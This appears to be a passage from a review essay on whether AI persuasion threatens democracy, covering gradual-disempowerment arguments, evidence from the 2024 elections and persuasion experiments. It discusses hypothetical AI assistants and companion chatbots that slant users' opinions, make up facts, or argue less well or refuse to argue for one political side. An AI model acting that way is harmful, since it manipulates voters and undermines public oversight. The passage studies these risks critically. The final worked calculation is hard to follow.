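One argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because they depend on people. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers. A belief or custom needs people to pass it on, so one that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. If AI systems come to write, select and spread much of what people read, a harmful idea could thrive without many healthy human followers. People slowly learned to recognise spam, but culture could change too fast for them to learn to recognise its dangers in the same way.

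Culture influences elections by shaping public opinion, including what people regard as a problem. Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about people losing the ability to resist and change course. People might also lose the wish to do so. This is an inference, but it follows naturally from their premise that culture forms preferences as well as expressing them. Voters who have come to find a situation normal will not vote to change it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that more direct democracy would solve the problem, because it would expose the state more fully to whatever had happened to the culture.

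Meanwhile, a government that gets its revenue from taxes on AI companies and polices its citizens with machines would depend less on their cooperation, so it would have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to oil states, which can ignore people they don't tax. They expect each change to make the others harder to reverse, as companies use their new wealth to influence both opinion and policy.

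Persuasion trials can test the first steps in this chain by measuring whether a slanted assistant changes its users' opinions and for how long. Trials could also test whether months of relying on an assistant make people less inclined to vote, complain or demand oversight of AI, a question researchers have so far neglected. A company could run a randomized trial of this among consenting users without trying to persuade them of anything.

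A trial of individuals can't test the later links. If AI changed the culture, the control group would be affected too, so comparing the groups would miss the change. If AI were introduced to whole regions at different times, as Fox News was, comparing the regions would reveal some of the effect. But no experiment can run long enough to show which ideas win out over decades, or how governments behave once they no longer need workers' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking indicators instead, such as the share of popular content that people still produce.

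So small effects in persuasion trials neither confirm nor refute the argument. They do count against the version in which a chatbot quietly talks a population out of its convictions, which the eight-week experiment suggests would be hard to do.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight back, and the history of technology is full of such conflicts. Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and coordinate, and answered that they might not, because the pressures on each system spill over into the others. This suggests that resistance could fail, but they give little reason to expect it to be weak, and Jedlička is right that it would be unusual for a society to slide into disaster without a serious struggle.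 The objection loses some force if the change weakens the wish to resist, because it is less clear what would make people mobilise against something they had come to like.

### The case for staying calm

Countries with nearly half the world's population held elections in 2024, and many commentators expected AI to wreck them. Simon and Altay conclude that AI had much less influence than ordinary politics, including politicians' own willingness to lie. They argue that this is because mass persuasion is hard with any tool. Partisanship often forms early in life and filters what people hear afterwards. Campaigns and their allies spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections and still had to compete for a few moments of attention. In commercial advertising, raising the budget by 1 percent typically raises sales by only about 0.1 percent.

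An AI system faces the same obstacles as any other persuader, and better arguments remove only one of them. Fact-checks, for instance, reliably correct false beliefs but hardly affect how people vote. The eight-week field experiment, published more than a year later, supports the point about attention.

The evidence from 2024 is the weakest part of the case. We can tell that AI did not swing elections by ten points, but a shift of half a point would have been undetectable. Chatbots were also less persuasive then, and fewer people asked them about politics. Most research on mass persuasion studies messages that people try to avoid, so its findings may not apply to an assistant they have chosen and trust.

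In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon replies to this last point that people discount information from politicians and media they dislike, and will learn to do the same with language models. He worries more about trust, because he thinks democracy suffers if people believe that AI has corrupted the news or the vote, even if the belief is false. This doesn't fit perfectly with the hope that suspicion will protect voters, since it could spread to accurate sources.

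Stafford is even more optimistic, arguing that models persuade mainly by offering facts and arguments, which is how people ought to be persuaded. On this view, a model that made up its facts would lose its audience's trust and, with it, its power to persuade. But the audience would have to find out. In experiments comparing models with human experts, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that inaccurate claims gave people as strong a sense of having learned something as accurate ones did. Trust might still collapse after a scandal, but journalists or auditors would trigger the collapse, probably after the model had been in use for some time.

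### The case for worry

Burtell and Woodside's *Artificial Influence* (2023), written before most of these experiments, expected AI to change who can persuade whom. They thought influence would pass to whoever had the money, data and expertise to run the systems, or faced the fewest rules. Ideas have usually spread from person to person, which takes time and gives others a chance to object. A system talking with millions of people at once could bypass that slow spread, and political institutions might be unprepared for the speed.

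Burtell and Woodside also expected the most persuasive systems to be ones that people have a relationship with. Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, had reached 660 million users by 2020, and according to its developers an average session lasted 23 exchanges, compared with nine between people texting each other. No experiment has tested anything like the scenario Burtell and Woodside imagine, in which a virtual partner asks its user what they thought of last night's debate and then gently casts doubt on one of the candidates.

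Some of their expectations now look doubtful. They thought persuasion worked best when it was personal, but in most experiments since, knowing more about the listener has added little. A sudden change in mass opinion would require millions of people to have long political conversations with language models at the same time, and so far they don't. The AI companion remains the hardest case to dismiss, because it would hold people's attention, which other persuaders have failed to do.

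Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues set out two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. In the first, rich campaigns, companies and governments get the best systems and their rivals do not. But they also point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots groups that could never afford a professional staff. Anyone can rent most of the models that beat the expert debaters.

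The second route still works when both sides have equal access to the same model, because the company that built it decides what it will argue and how well. Suppose two campaigns share a rate of 0.1 equally, and the model moves people 12.9 points for one side but 9.9 for the other. After a year the average has shifted by 0.05 × 3 × 2.37, or about 0.4 points. If the model refuses to argue for the second side at all, and that side has nothing to replace it with, the shift is 1.5 points. Competition between suppliers would limit this, and outsiders could catch obvious bias by giving the model the same task for each side and comparing the results. A slightly weaker argument is much harder to spot than a refusal, particularly when one side's case may really be weaker, and somebody would have to decide how persuasive each side ought to have been.
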